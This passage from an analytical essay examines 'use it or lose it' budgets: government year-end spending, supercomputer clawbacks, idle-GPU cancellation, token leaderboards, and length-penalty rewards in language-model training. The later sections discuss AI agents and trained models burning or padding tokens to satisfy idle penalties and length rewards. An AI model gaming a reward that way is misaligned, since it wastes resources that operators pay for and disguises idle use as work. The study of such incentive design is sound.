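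Liebman and Mahoney estimated how much rollover could save, using a longer version of their model with settings chosen to reproduce the September surge and the drop in ratings. In the simulation, Congress could allow rollover, cut the agency's budget by 13% and still get the same value from the agency's spending. The figure was about 20% under a different assumption about how quickly returns diminish, so the size of the saving depends a good deal on the model.

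A short grace period achieved most of the gain, with one month achieving 41% and four months 90%. In the simulation, the spending rush doesn't move to the new deadline, because the agency has received its next budget by then and no longer needs to hold the old money in reserve. It can therefore spend that money gradually on things worth buying.

The gain from letting an agency save unspent money depends on what Congress does with the next budget. If Congress subtracts every dollar the agency saved, the agency gains nothing by saving and will spend everything in September as before. Liebman and Mahoney prove that this happens when Congress can't bind itself. But in their simulation, a 25% chance that Congress would let the agency keep its savings was enough to produce more than half of the gain. They also show that letting the agency keep half of its savings is never the best policy, because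 the agency will still make some poor purchases to avoid losing the other half.

### The ratchet effect

Congress could also base every later budget on what the agency spent, which would be worse than subtracting the savings once. An agency that returned 10 million dollars would then lose another 10 million each year that the lower figure lasted. This is the ratchet effect, for which Liebman and Mahoney cite a 1985 paper by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole on planning under incomplete information. The planner doesn't know how much the agency needs and learns from the agency's behavior. The agency knows this, so it has a reason not to reveal that it could manage with less.

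Liebman and Mahoney's model has no ratchet. In the model, Congress can infer from a large September surge that needs were below average earlier in the year, but not how high the average is, which is what it wants to know when it sets the budget. Expiring funds and uncertain needs are therefore enough to produce the surge, and a ratchet would add to it.

It is unclear how often governments cut budgets that were not fully spent. Officials widely fear that unspent money will lead to smaller budgets, but *December fever in public finance* (Eichenauer, 2016) found no evidence in the research literature that it does. Even so, the fear alone is enough to give officials an incentive to spend what is left.

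### Other countries and other explanations

Year-end spending rushes are common enough to have nicknames in several countries. Canada's is called "March Madness" because its fiscal year ends in March. In Austria and Germany, the term is *Dezemberfieber*, or "December fever". *December fever rages* (Christl and Köppl-Turyna, 2017) reports that the Austrian government pays out around 17% more in December than in an average month, and suggests letting agencies keep a reserve of up to 3%. *Reducing "Dezemberfieber"* (Siemroth, 2022) reviews the economic research and concludes that officials have strong incentives to spend what remains of their budgets before it expires.

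Eichenauer compared what the governments of 27 countries paid into World Bank funds between 2002 and 2013. Their fiscal years end at different times, which helps to separate the effect of the deadline from that of the season. Payments rose at the end of the fiscal year, but less in countries with more effective bureaucracies. Her explanation, which she calls "simple and almost dull", is that ending the year with exactly nothing left requires good staff, software and reporting, which many governments lack.

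However, these payments aren't necessarily wasteful. The World Bank funds have no yearly deadline, so a government can pay in money that is about to expire and leave it there until someone has a good use for it. The money counts as spent, but in effect the government has rolled it over. Eichenauer compares the funds to savings accounts.

The British experience is harder to reconcile with Liebman and Mahoney. The United Kingdom allowed departments to carry money forward, but according to the studies Eichenauer reviews, year-end surges didn't shrink much. In one of these studies, Baumann attributes the surges to procrastination. Officials put off finding and managing good projects because the work takes effort all year, while parliament judges the results only at the end. Baumann also objects that Liebman and Mahoney's simulation needs an implausible amount of uncertainty, more than ten times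 the error professional forecasters make about figures such as unemployment.

Letting agencies roll over unused funds should help if they are saving for emergencies, but if they are procrastinating, it removes the deadline that finally makes them act. In a 2016 draft, Eichenauer found no clear evidence for either explanation. In a later version, Eichenauer (2020) reports that unexpected demands during the year reduce spending at its end, as one would expect if agencies had been keeping a reserve for them. Precaution therefore seems to explain some of the year-end spending, though the British case suggests it doesn't explain all of it.

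Some institutions have doubted that the United States has a problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 1980 and 1985 that agencies spent somewhat more in the last quarter of the year. In 1998 it concluded that reforms had probably made the problem smaller, but it couldn't check because too many agencies had failed to file their quarterly figures. Liebman and Mahoney say the 1998 conclusion was wrong.

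The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's *Do governments go Christmas shopping* lists the United States with Finland as a country without a year-end spike. The disagreement over the United States may come from counting different kinds of spending. Only about 15% of US federal spending in 2009 went on purchases, and most of the rest, such as pensions and interest, can't surge in September. So even a fivefold rise in purchases in the last week of the fiscal year would shift only about 1% of the year's total spending, which could be easy to miss in a chart of that total.

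### The newest American deadlines

Open the Books, which campaigns against government waste, reports in *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners* that the Pentagon committed 93.4 billion dollars to grants and contracts in September 2025, including 50.1 billion in the last five working days. The group calls this the largest monthly total for any federal agency since at least 2008. It was a fairly ordinary share of the year's purchases, though. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts' 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) puts the Pentagon's contracts for fiscal 2025 at 521 billion dollars, so September accounted for about 18% and the last five working days for a little under 10%. Between 2004 and 2009, the Pentagon spent 16% in the last month and 8.6% in the last week. The comparison is rough because Open the Books includes grants, but the rush seems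 to have grown mainly because the budget grew.

Not all of it was waste. The month's purchases included nearly 9 million dollars of crab and lobster, which made headlines. Khurshudyan (2026), in *'Use it or lose it'*, quotes a defence analyst, Jerry McGinn, who thinks the food was probably for troops on long deployments. He also points out that Congress kept the Pentagon on stopgap funding for much of 2025, which left more to spend in the second half. But he confirms that agencies typically hold back bulk orders of furniture and technology until September to use up what is left. The Pentagon spent 225.6 million dollars on furniture that September, compared with an average of 38.8 million in other months.

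An agency loses nothing by spending leftover money that is about to expire, but it may still let the money lapse if its leaders don't want to spend it. Lieberman (2026), in *Trump's Education Department Is Letting Tens of Millions of Dollars Expire*, found that the US Department of Education let more than $75 million lapse in fiscal 2025, including a tenth of the money for its civil rights office. The department had laid off hundreds of staff and cancelled grants, and its leaders had little desire to spend the money Congress had approved.

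The department's research office had the opposite experience a year later. It committed close to $250 million between July and September 2026, up from $87 million in the previous three months, according to Education Week's *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (2026). The White House had withheld much of the money until the middle of the year, and a federal judge then ordered the office to spend it by the deadline. The spending figures alone could make this look like the usual rush by officials who wanted to use up their budget.

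The White House has also begun to cancel money just before it expires. In late September 2026, President Trump proposed to withdraw $810 million, too late for Congress to act before the deadline. The year before, he had withdrawn $4.9 billion the same way. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) notes that GAO considers the practice unlawful and that the courts haven't settled the matter. An agency that expects such a withdrawal has another reason to spend before September, because it may lose any money it saves.

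### When the government takes back only a part

A 2025 law gave the Pentagon about $152 billion to spend over several years. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon races to spend $152B reconciliation pot* (2026), any part not under contract by October 1, 2026 would shrink by 8.3%. Of all these rules, this partial clawback comes closest to a small idle penalty, since it would take about 8 cents of each idle dollar.

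By late April the Pentagon had put only 26 billion dollars under contract, so about 10 billion was at risk. It then committed most of the remainder in five months. ExecutiveGov's *Hurst* puts the total at the end of September at 148.5 billion dollars, or 97.5%, which the Pentagon called a record. These are early estimates that may still change slightly, according to The Vanguard's *Pentagon obligated $148.5B of $152.4B in OBBBA funding* (2026). The Pentagon deliberately held back some of the remaining 3.9 billion dollars so that three of its investment offices would have money the following year. This is roughly what one would expect from an organisation that faces a small charge and has a better use for the money later.

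The rush can't be attributed to the cut alone, because the government had released the money slowly and the Pentagon's leaders wanted their priorities funded quickly. No similar fund without the cut exists for comparison. No one yet knows how good the contracts are, but one official told Breaking Defense that the offices were struggling to meet the deadline while ensuring fair prices and adequate oversight.

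The European Union applies a harsher rule to its cohesion money, which mainly supports poorer regions. It cancels any part of an allocation still unspent after two or three years. In Liebman and Mahoney's simulation, two-year budgets achieved 70% of the gain from full rollover and three-year budgets 90%, which is some reason to prefer this rule to a yearly deadline. But as the deadline approaches, regions have the same incentive to spend as US agencies do in September, because they lose any money they haven't spent.

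### From departments to AI agents

A department spends its leftover money because it still gets something for it. Let *w* be what one more leftover unit is worth to whoever holds it, while λ and δ remain the idle penalty and the burn cost. The holder will use the unit if

$$w+\lambda>\delta$$

For a department, λ is zero, but *w* is usually positive because even a mediocre IT project or a new set of chairs has some value, and this gives the department a reason to spend leftover money. For an AI agent that has finished its only task, *w* is about zero, but an idle penalty λ would still give it a reason to use up its remaining budget.

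A penalty would also create a stronger incentive to spend than expiry does. Under expiry, an official has no reason to buy something worth less than the trouble of buying it. If the Treasury also charged 20 cents for every unspent dollar, the official would do better to buy even useless things, as long as the trouble came to less than 20 cents per dollar. Departments spend nearly all of their budgets without such a charge, so it seems safe to expect that an agent that responds to its score and can use up its grant with little effort would do the same under a penalty.

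The evidence on quality carries over less well to AI agents. At agencies other than Justice, late projects scored 4.7 out of 10 on average, and the rest 6.6. That is a real drop, but a project that scores 4.7 still has some value, while an agent that runs its chips for nothing wastes everything it uses. Most of these purchases wouldn't even count as burning, because the department could have returned the money without charge and preferred to buy something. Part of the drop may also be due to tired officials who had too many contracts to sign, which isn't a problem for an AI agent with 40 spare GPU-hours. So the rise of 2.2 to 5.6 times in the odds of a lower score doesn't measure how much an agent would waste.

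The Justice Department is the most useful case for anyone designing a rule for agents, because its year-end spending rush nearly disappeared when the law changed what happened to unspent money. This supports the view that people use up budgets because they would otherwise lose the money, and that they largely stop when they can keep it.

None of these studies, however, measures whether the threat of losing money makes anyone ask for less. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, Congress chooses the budget without a request from the agency, and their purchase data begin after Congress has set the amounts. The case for an idle penalty is that it would restrain requests. The record of government budgets contains little evidence about this beyond Senator Coburn's complaint that a department that stood to lose no money was keeping more than it needed.

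## What happens when idle computing time is taken away?

Scientists have to request a specific amount of time on a research supercomputer, much as an AI agent would through a request channel. The centre can then compare the amount requested with the amount used, and many centres take back unused time partway through the year. Some universities also cancel jobs whose chips sit idle. At some technology companies, employees who used little AI had reason to fear that their low use made them look bad.

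### Supercomputers that take time back

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California awards each project a number of node-hours for the year. A node is one of the many computers that make up the machine. In their proposals, researchers also estimate how much of the award they will use in each quarter. NERSC (2024) told them that it would check their use against these estimates in April, July and October, and remove half of any shortfall:

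$$\text{hours removed}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{planned use}-\text{actual use})$$

If a project with 10,000 node-hours planned to use 2,500 in the first quarter but used only 1,000, it would lose 750. The lost hours go to managers at the US Department of Energy, who can give them to other projects.

This clawback hurts researchers more than it would hurt an agent that has finished its only task, because they may still want the hours later in the year. But they can ask for more time, and NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* states that projects that have exhausted their award can still run jobs in a separate "overrun" queue. According to a meeting note on the website of CERN, the European physics laboratory, NERSC added 50,000 CPU hours after one project ran out and got in touch.

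The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), near Chicago, uses thresholds instead of a formula. Its *Pullback Policy* covers projects in INCITE, a national programme for large scientific computations. A project that has used less than 15% of its award by May 1 can lose up to 15% of its unused balance, and one that has used less than 10% can lose up to 30%. By September 1, a project that has used less than 50% can lose up to 33% of the balance, one below 33% can lose up to 50%, and one below 10% can lose up to 75%. Staff decide each case in discussion with the lead researchers.

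The Energy Department has recently tightened its rule for another programme, ALCC. In the 2024–25 programme year, the department's computing office, ASCR, checked usage once, in mid-January, and took a quarter of the unused balance from projects that had used less than 10% of their time. Under ASCR's *Allocation Reduction Information* for 2026, that check moves to November 1. A second check follows in March, and projects that have still used less than a quarter of their time will lose half of their remaining time.

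### Two projects with the same total

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado also checks projects against their own plans. Its *Resource Allocation Reductions* illustrates the policy with two invented projects, each with 100,000 units of computing time. "Renewables" plans to use 25,000 units in every quarter. "Efficiency" expects to spend the first quarter on development, so it plans to use 10,000 units then and 30,000 in each of the other quarters. Each project then uses 9,000 units in the first quarter, 20,000 in the second and 25,000 in the third.

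After the first quarter, Renewables has used 36% of what it planned. For use between 20% and 40%, NLR removes 55% of the planned amount, which comes to 13,750 units. Efficiency has used 90% of its plan and loses nothing. It also stays above 70% at the next two checks, which is enough to avoid a cut. Efficiency therefore starts the last quarter with 46,000 units, and Renewables with 32,250. (NLR's own total for Renewables is 33,500, because the example later gives the first cut as 12,500.)

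The two projects asked for the same amount and used the machine identically, but one predicted its timing better and kept 13,750 more units. Researchers therefore have a reason to think about when they will need the machine, which a penalty on units left at the end would not give them.

However, NLR and NERSC cut projects that use their time later than planned but not projects that use it earlier, so a researcher who is unsure has an incentive to predict late use. Someone who assigned the whole award to the last quarter could not fall behind the plan at any check. NERSC says it will step in if forecasts across the whole centre put too much use in one quarter, but a single project's forecast would hardly affect that total.

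The checks also do little to discourage researchers from requesting too much time. Efficiency enters the last quarter with 16,000 more units than it planned to use then, and it keeps them all. A researcher can therefore pad a request without losing the extra units by scheduling them for the end of the year.

### Does it pay to burn time before a check?

A project that has fallen behind could run pointless jobs just before a check, but whether this helps depends on the rule. Suppose a project has 100,000 hours, planned to use 25,000 by now, and has found a good use for only 9,000. Under NERSC's 2024 formula it loses 8,000 hours, half the shortfall, and has 83,000 left. If it instead burns 16,000 hours to catch up with its plan, it avoids the cut but has only 75,000 left, because the burned hours come out of its own award.

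The same sums for the other two centres come out differently. The Argonne row uses the May check and assumes the largest permitted cut.

| Centre | Left if it burns nothing | Burned to avoid any cut | Left after burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERSC | 83,000 | 16,000 | 75,000 |
| NLR | 77,250 | 8,500 | 82,500 |
| Argonne | 63,700 | 6,000 | 85,000 |

At NLR and Argonne, a project just below a threshold can avoid losing many hours by burning a few. Argonne's staff can use their judgement, though, and might question a project that suddenly doubled its use in the last week of April. NERSC's formula avoids the problem because it has no thresholds and removes less than one hour for each hour of shortfall. A project that wants its time later in the year therefore keeps more of it by accepting the cut than by burning hours to avoid it.

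NERSC's records fit this. Near the end of the first quarter of 2024, more than half of its projects had used less than 8% of their awarded time, and more than a fifth had used none. The first check was only weeks away, but a project that had planned to spread its use evenly over the year and was still at 8% would lose only 8.5% of its award.

Later in the year, NERSC counted the projects that had already used at least 90% of their original GPU award and those on pace to do so.

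| Date in 2024 | On pace to use 90% | Already used 90% |
|---|---|---|
| April 1 | 27.0% | 7.3% |
| July 1 | 36.3% | 14.1% |
| October 1 | 39.7% | 23.9% |

The two columns can be added only if no project appears in both. NERSC describes the second column as how many "others" had used 90%, which suggests that they don't overlap. In that case, 36.4% of projects were on course on October 1 to leave more than a tenth of their original award unused. If the first column includes the second, the figure is 60.3%. There had already been two rounds of cuts by then, and another was two weeks away.

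Some of those projects could no longer have reached 90% because NERSC had already taken too many of their hours. They could have prevented this by running pointless jobs but didn't, so clawback alone evidently doesn't make everyone burn their hours. Some projects may still have run needless jobs, since those that did would count as on pace. The table also can't show whether the cuts raised useful work, because it has no year without cuts for comparison.

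### A smaller award the next year

Researchers may have a stronger reason to burn computing time to protect next year's award than to avoid a cut this year. GlueX, a physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, had 200,000 node-hours at NERSC for 2025. Early that year the team found better settings for its software and then processed two full data sets with far fewer hours than planned. By late December it had used 86,000 node-hours.

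For 2026 it received 50,000. In a message from Jefferson Lab (2025), Alexander Austregesilo, who holds the award, told colleagues that this was significantly less than they had asked for. He assumed their low use was part of the reason. He added that they could apply for more if they used all 50,000 by summer.

This is one physicist's guess about a decision he didn't make. He also thought that 50,000 hours would be nearly enough for the next data set, so the smaller award may have been a sensible correction. But the team believed that making its software more efficient had contributed to the smaller award, and that belief is enough to produce the ratchet effect.

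The GlueX case is weak evidence on whether clawbacks make requests more honest. The team still asked for much more than it got, and it may have had good reasons to. To find out, a centre would have to compare requests from before and after it introduced its rule, preferably also with those from a similar centre without one. NERSC, Argonne and NLR explain how they cut awards but don't offer that comparison.

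### Cancelling jobs on idle GPUs

Universities that cancel idle jobs act within hours instead of months. At the University of Florida, an automated system ends a job if any of its GPUs shows 0% use for an hour. The university says this has helped shorten queues and get more work through the machine, but gives no figures.

The university's guidance includes a question about running something just to keep a GPU busy, and the university says that some users "have found ways to run fake workloads". It now suspends these users' accounts for two weeks and requires their sponsor to take responsibility for preventing a repeat. After further violations, students can be referred to the university's conduct office, and people from outside the university lose access permanently.

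The university runs the machine and is describing its own users, so this is better evidence of burning than an anonymous employee's complaint. But the university doesn't say how many users did it or how it caught them.

Fake workloads are attractive partly because some legitimate work leaves a GPU idle. For example, a researcher may have a language model produce answers on a GPU and then evaluate them on an ordinary processor. Florida suggests splitting such work into a chain of jobs, and it asks people who work interactively to cancel their session whenever they take a break. Following this advice means reorganising the work and perhaps queuing again. Writing a small program that passes the test by keeping GPU use above zero may be easier.

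Other universities give more warning. Northeastern University's monitoring program emails users after 15 minutes of low use and cancels the job if low use lasts an hour (Northeastern Research Computing, *IdleBot*). The University of Virginia emails users whose jobs don't use the GPU in their first three hours or later leave it idle for five hours in a row, and ends the job only if the user ignores two emails (UVA Research Computing, *User Notification and Enforcement*, 2025). It exempts jobs that run on purchased time, presumably because those users have already paid for their idle hours.

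Florida's remark about queues is weak evidence that these rules work. Northeastern's documentation explains its rule but reports no results, and Virginia announced its rule before enforcing it. Waiting times would be a better measure of the effect than the share of GPUs in use, which would be misleading because a fake workload raises it while still keeping others from using the GPU.

A test for zero use also misses much of the waste. According to Boston University's *Research Computing at CDS* (2026), researchers reserved 49,437 GPU-hours between July and September 2026 but used the equivalent of only 26,601. Some of the gap may come from GPUs that did nothing, which Florida's rule would catch, but the rule would miss a job that ran four GPUs at a tenth of their capacity.

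Princeton University's *Job Defense Shield* cancels jobs at 0% GPU use, which Princeton calls the program's most popular feature, but it only emails users about partial waste, such as low GPU use or excessive time limits. In a conference talk abstract, Princeton staff explain that people who reserve too many processors or too much memory often do so by accident or because they have misunderstood something. For those people, an email may do as much good as a penalty, and it gives them no reason to fake usage.

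### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

In 2026, internal leaderboards at Amazon and Meta ranked employees by the number of tokens they consumed. This was somewhat like an idle penalty in that it encouraged use, but without discouraging requests. Employees didn't have to request a grant, and their employer paid for the tokens. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about burning tokens, but not about how an idle penalty affects requests.

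The boards were also meant to encourage employees to try new tools, which an idle penalty is not. Gil Luria, a technology analyst interviewed in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), argues that most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. An employee who wastes some tokens while learning to use a tool may be doing what the company wants. But Luria also warned that people who hear they will succeed by using more of something will use more of it.

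The first reports of needless tasks at Amazon came from anonymous employees. Maruccia (2026), in *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*, says three employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running the tasks with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for agents. According to The Decoder, Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and one employee told the Financial Times that managers were looking at token counts despite the company's assurance about performance reviews.

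Other employees later admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the leaderboard. One had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. These accounts are first-hand, but they too are anonymous, and they don't show how common cheating was.

Amazon closed the leaderboard, called Kirorank, in May. It officially announced that the board had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, according to 404 Media. But Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff it closed because employees had artificially inflated their token use, which had cost Amazon money. He asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". The Financial Times reported his remarks, which heise online cites in *Too much tokenmaxxing?* (2026). Amazon also told the newspaper that a group of employees had created the board and that it was never an approved tool.

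If the newspaper quoted Treadwell correctly, a named executive accepted the main claim of the anonymous staff. How much they wasted is still unknown.

Amazon then adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which reportedly tracks how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. Running an agent without a useful task should no longer help, though a determined employee could presumably still produce code that nobody needs.

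Amazon stated its position publicly in October, when Terk Terkowitz, one of its most senior engineers, wrote in a memo that token counts were a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). He wrote that an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should document why, and that this is "a finding, not a failing". An idle penalty, by contrast, applies even when the engineer has documented a good reason for leaving the resource unused.

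But Amazon still uses the numbers. Terkowitz believes they correlate well with results that matter. He encourages managers to look at both the lightest and the heaviest users on their teams, and to check whether the heaviest users' output has risen along with their use. The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026) adds that the company hasn't capped anyone's tokens.

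The evidence of waste at Meta is weaker. An employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It covered about 85,000 staff and displayed the 250 heaviest users. People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down* reports that the leaderboard awarded badges such as "Token Legend". Staff used around 60 trillion tokens over 30 days, including 281 billion by the top user.

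Clubic's *Chez Meta, les employés préféraient l'IA d'un concurrent* estimates that 60 trillion tokens would cost about 900 million dollars at Claude's public prices, though what Meta paid is unknown. At the same rate, the top user's share would cost about 4 million dollars. These amounts don't prove waste, since agents can use enormous numbers of tokens on real work by rereading the same long files. Clubic also says, without naming a source, that some employees left agents running idle for hours to climb the ranking.

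Meta closed the board in April, within days of the first press reports. It told staff the reason was leaked data and didn't mention waste. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, has defended heavy spending on tokens. Roytburg quotes him as saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive, and that there should be "No limit".

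Elsewhere, tokenmaxxing became less popular as costs rose. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) quotes Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, who said that token costs at the large companies her firm advises had been doubling almost every other month. In her example, a company that spends $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers spends $4 million a month in total. Uber said it had used up its 2026 token budget in four months. Some companies have since limited their employees' tokens, and others send easy questions to cheaper models. These accounts don't measure how much needless use stopped.

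### Who pays for the waste?

The table compares one example of each rule.

| | What the operator measures | An easy way to fake it | Who bears most of the cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clawback at NERSC | Use compared with the project's own plan | Run needless jobs | The project, from its own award | Many projects stayed behind and lost time |
| Cancellation at Florida | Whether any GPU has been at 0% for an hour | Run a small fake workload | Other users, who wait longer | Shorter queues, by the university's account, but also fake workloads and suspensions |
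| Leaderboard at Amazon | Tokens consumed | Give an agent a needless task | The employer | Inflated counts, higher costs and closure |

All three are technically easy to fake. Submitting a pointless job to a supercomputer takes little more effort than setting an agent to work on nothing. The main difference is that a NERSC project uses up hours it could use later, while a Florida user or an Amazon employee wastes mostly other people's resources. That would explain why reports of faking come from Florida and Amazon, although supercomputing centres may also be worse at noticing it, because a simulation run at needlessly fine detail looks much like real science.

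An AI agent that has finished its only task is more like the Amazon employee than the NERSC project. It has no later use for the remaining hours, and someone else pays for them, so under an idle penalty it would save nothing for itself by leaving them unused.

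## Do language models use up a budget when training penalises using less?

Several research groups have trained language models with a reward that falls when the model uses fewer tokens than its budget. They wanted to let users set how long a model thinks before it answers, because reasoning models can use thousands of tokens on a simple sum. They weren't testing idle penalties, but some of their formulas contain one, and the trained models' behaviour shows its effect.

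In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt with a formula called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely. Over thousands of problems, behaviour that tends to raise the score becomes habitual. This doesn't require the model to have access to the formula or a goal of scoring well.

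Only differences in reward between attempts at the same problem affect training. If every attempt is correct, even a small reward for length decides which ones the training favours. This happens mostly on easy problems, which also leave the most budget unused.

### Training a model to hit a target

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is very small, and gave it mathematics problems with an added instruction to think for a certain number of tokens. The number varied at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained a version called L1-Exact with the reward

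$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,\bigl|n_{\text{target}}-n_{\text{used}}\bigr|$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second subtracts 0.0003 points for each token above or below the target, so it acts as an idle penalty whenever the model uses too few tokens.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 600 tokens when the target is 3,600. If it stops there, it loses 0.9 points for the 3,000 unused tokens and scores 0.1. If it continues to 3,600 tokens and gives the same answer, it scores 1. The formula doesn't penalise wasted tokens, so the content of the extra tokens doesn't affect the score. With a target of 4,000, the model would score −0.02 for stopping at 600 tokens with the right answer, which is less than the 0 it would score for using all 4,000 and getting the answer wrong.

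L1-Exact learned to fill its length targets. On mathematics problems, the average length of its answers was within about 3% of what the prompt asked for. But answers that are too long and too short cancel out in that average. Without that cancellation, the typical error was 18%. After 500 more training steps, this error fell to 10%, but accuracy at long targets slipped slightly.

The habit partly carried over to MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average error there was about 40%, mostly at high targets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that this is because long reasoning helps less on such questions, which would mean that the model stopped early but still used roughly 60% of the requested tokens. The additional training cut the error to 24%, so the model probably became more likely to fill a budget even when that was of little use.

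A model without this training is less likely to fill a generous budget. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a somewhat larger model, used 735 tokens when the prompt asked for 1,024 and 433 when it asked for 256. Its lengths tended towards what the problems seemed to require, and its accuracy was about the same at every budget.

However, L1-Exact was also instructed to use the whole target, so a model that thinks for 3,600 tokens when asked for 3,600 is doing what Aggarwal and Welleck wanted. The extra tokens weren't always wasted either, because accuracy rose with length. But each doubling added about the same amount of accuracy, so going from 1,800 to 3,600 tokens gained only about as much as going from 512 to 1,024.

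### Rewarding leftovers, or ignoring them

Aggarwal and Welleck also made L1-Max, which treats the number in the prompt as a maximum. Its reward is

$$\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\operatorname{clip}\bigl(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}}-n_{\text{used}})+0.5,\;0,\;1\bigr)$$

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer that uses exactly the maximum scores 0.5. The score falls for each token over the maximum and rises for each token saved, until it reaches 1. This goes further than dropping the idle penalty, because it rewards the model for leaving tokens unused. If α is again 0.0003, our model scores 1 for stopping at 600 tokens and only 0.5 for continuing to 3,600.

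L1-Max often did better than L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens. In one comparison at short lengths, it solved 46.2% of the problems with an average of 720 tokens, while L1-Exact solved 41.2% with 758. But Aggarwal and Welleck made L1-Max by training L1-Exact for another 120 steps, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training.

Rewarding a model for unused tokens can also make it stop too soon. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained their own version of L1-Max, starting from another small model. With a maximum of 4,096 tokens, it used 1,245 on average. Its accuracy on four mathematics tests was 51.4%, compared with 56.9% for the small model before this training. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy fell from 28.9% to 20.0%.

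They propose a method called LASER that does not penalise unused tokens. It adds a bonus of 0.5 to any correct answer within the target, however short. With a target of 4,096 tokens, their model reached 58.7% accuracy and used an average of 3,636 tokens. The length of its answers depended heavily on difficulty, ranging from about 1,900 tokens on the easiest of the four tests to 5,900 on AIME. The model could exceed the target, as it did on AIME, and lose only the bonus, so the comparison with L1-Max reflects more than how each method treats unused tokens.

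### A light penalty for finishing early

In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) penalise both sides of the target but punish overruns much more. They insert markers into the model's reasoning to show how much of the budget remains. The reward gives 0.7 points for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format, and up to 0.15 for length:

$$0.15\,\max\!\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{B-n}{B}\right)^{2},\;0\right)$$

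Here *B* is the budget, *n* is the number of tokens used, and γ is 1 for an answer within the budget and 16 for one above it. An answer a quarter over the budget loses all 0.15 points, while one a quarter under it loses less than 0.01.

The table gives the score of a correct answer under each reward when the budget is 3,600 tokens, with α set to 0.0003 for L1-Max. The scales differ, so only the comparison within a row matters.

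| Reward | Stops at 600 tokens | Uses 3,600 | Uses 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| L1-Max | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| LASER | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| BudgetThinker | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Under BudgetThinker, our model loses about 0.1 points by stopping at 600 tokens, much less than the 0.7 it gets for a correct answer. But when all its attempts are correct, the longer ones score higher, so training still favours using the full budget on easy problems.

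Unlike L1-Exact, BudgetThinker uses a prompt that asks the model to answer "within" the budget, but its reward favours using all of it. Wen and colleagues report that the model uses effectively the whole budget without large overruns, and they count this as an advantage over a rival method whose answers often end early. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, 95% of BudgetThinker's answers to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems finished within the limit.

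Wen and colleagues argue that stopping early can hurt accuracy on complex problems. But on AIME 2024, their hardest test, the three models they compared did about equally well. At 10,000 tokens, BudgetThinker and the original model both solved 28.9%, and the rival model solved 27.8%. BudgetThinker did better on two easier tests, but Wen and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty for finishing early, so the penalty's effect on accuracy is unknown.

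The researchers tried to prevent padding. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on worked examples whose budgets were the answer's length rounded up to the next multiple of 50 tokens. The answers therefore usually ended slightly before the budget did, which was meant to teach the model to stop when it was done. But the gap was never more than 49 tokens, so although the model may have learned not to pad the last few lines, it had no examples in which 600 tokens were enough and 3,000 were left over.

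Other designers have disagreed about whether to penalise unused budget. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) tells the model to use exactly its budget and lowers the reward linearly as the model goes over or under. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) deliberately avoids making the model match its budget, to leave it free to explore different ways of reasoning.

### When the model names its own budget

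None of these models set its own budget, so they provide evidence about whether models use up a budget but not about how much they would request. *SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to letting a model request its budget. Its model writes an estimate of the tokens it will need before solving the problem.

Two parts of the reward depend on this number, *b*. The first is a budget penalty, which takes away 0.4 points if *b* is larger than the number of tokens the original model used on the same problem. The penalty doesn't apply if the original model got the problem wrong.

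The second part compares the stated budget with the length of the answer, ℓ. A correct answer scores 0.5 if ℓ differs from *b* by more than a fraction α of *b*. Inside that band it scores

$$0.5+0.25\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,\bigl|\ell-(1-\alpha)\,b\bigr|}{2\alpha b}\right)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 at the bottom of the band and falls to 0.5 at the top. With a 10% band, a model that states a budget of 1,000 tokens does best by using 900 and loses half a point if it uses 600. A narrow band therefore works as an idle penalty with some tolerance.

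The band alone can't make the model request a smaller budget. It depends only on the ratio of the answer's length to the budget, so requesting 500 tokens and using 450 scores the same as requesting 5,000 and using 4,500. Only the budget penalty directly discourages a large request. It resembles the request charge in the earlier formula, but it is a fixed amount and applies only when the request exceeds an outside estimate of need.

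Li and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The table gives accuracy and average length on three sets of mathematics problems, from easy (GSM8K) to very hard (AIME 2025). All the trained versions except L1-Max also had to follow the format.

| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
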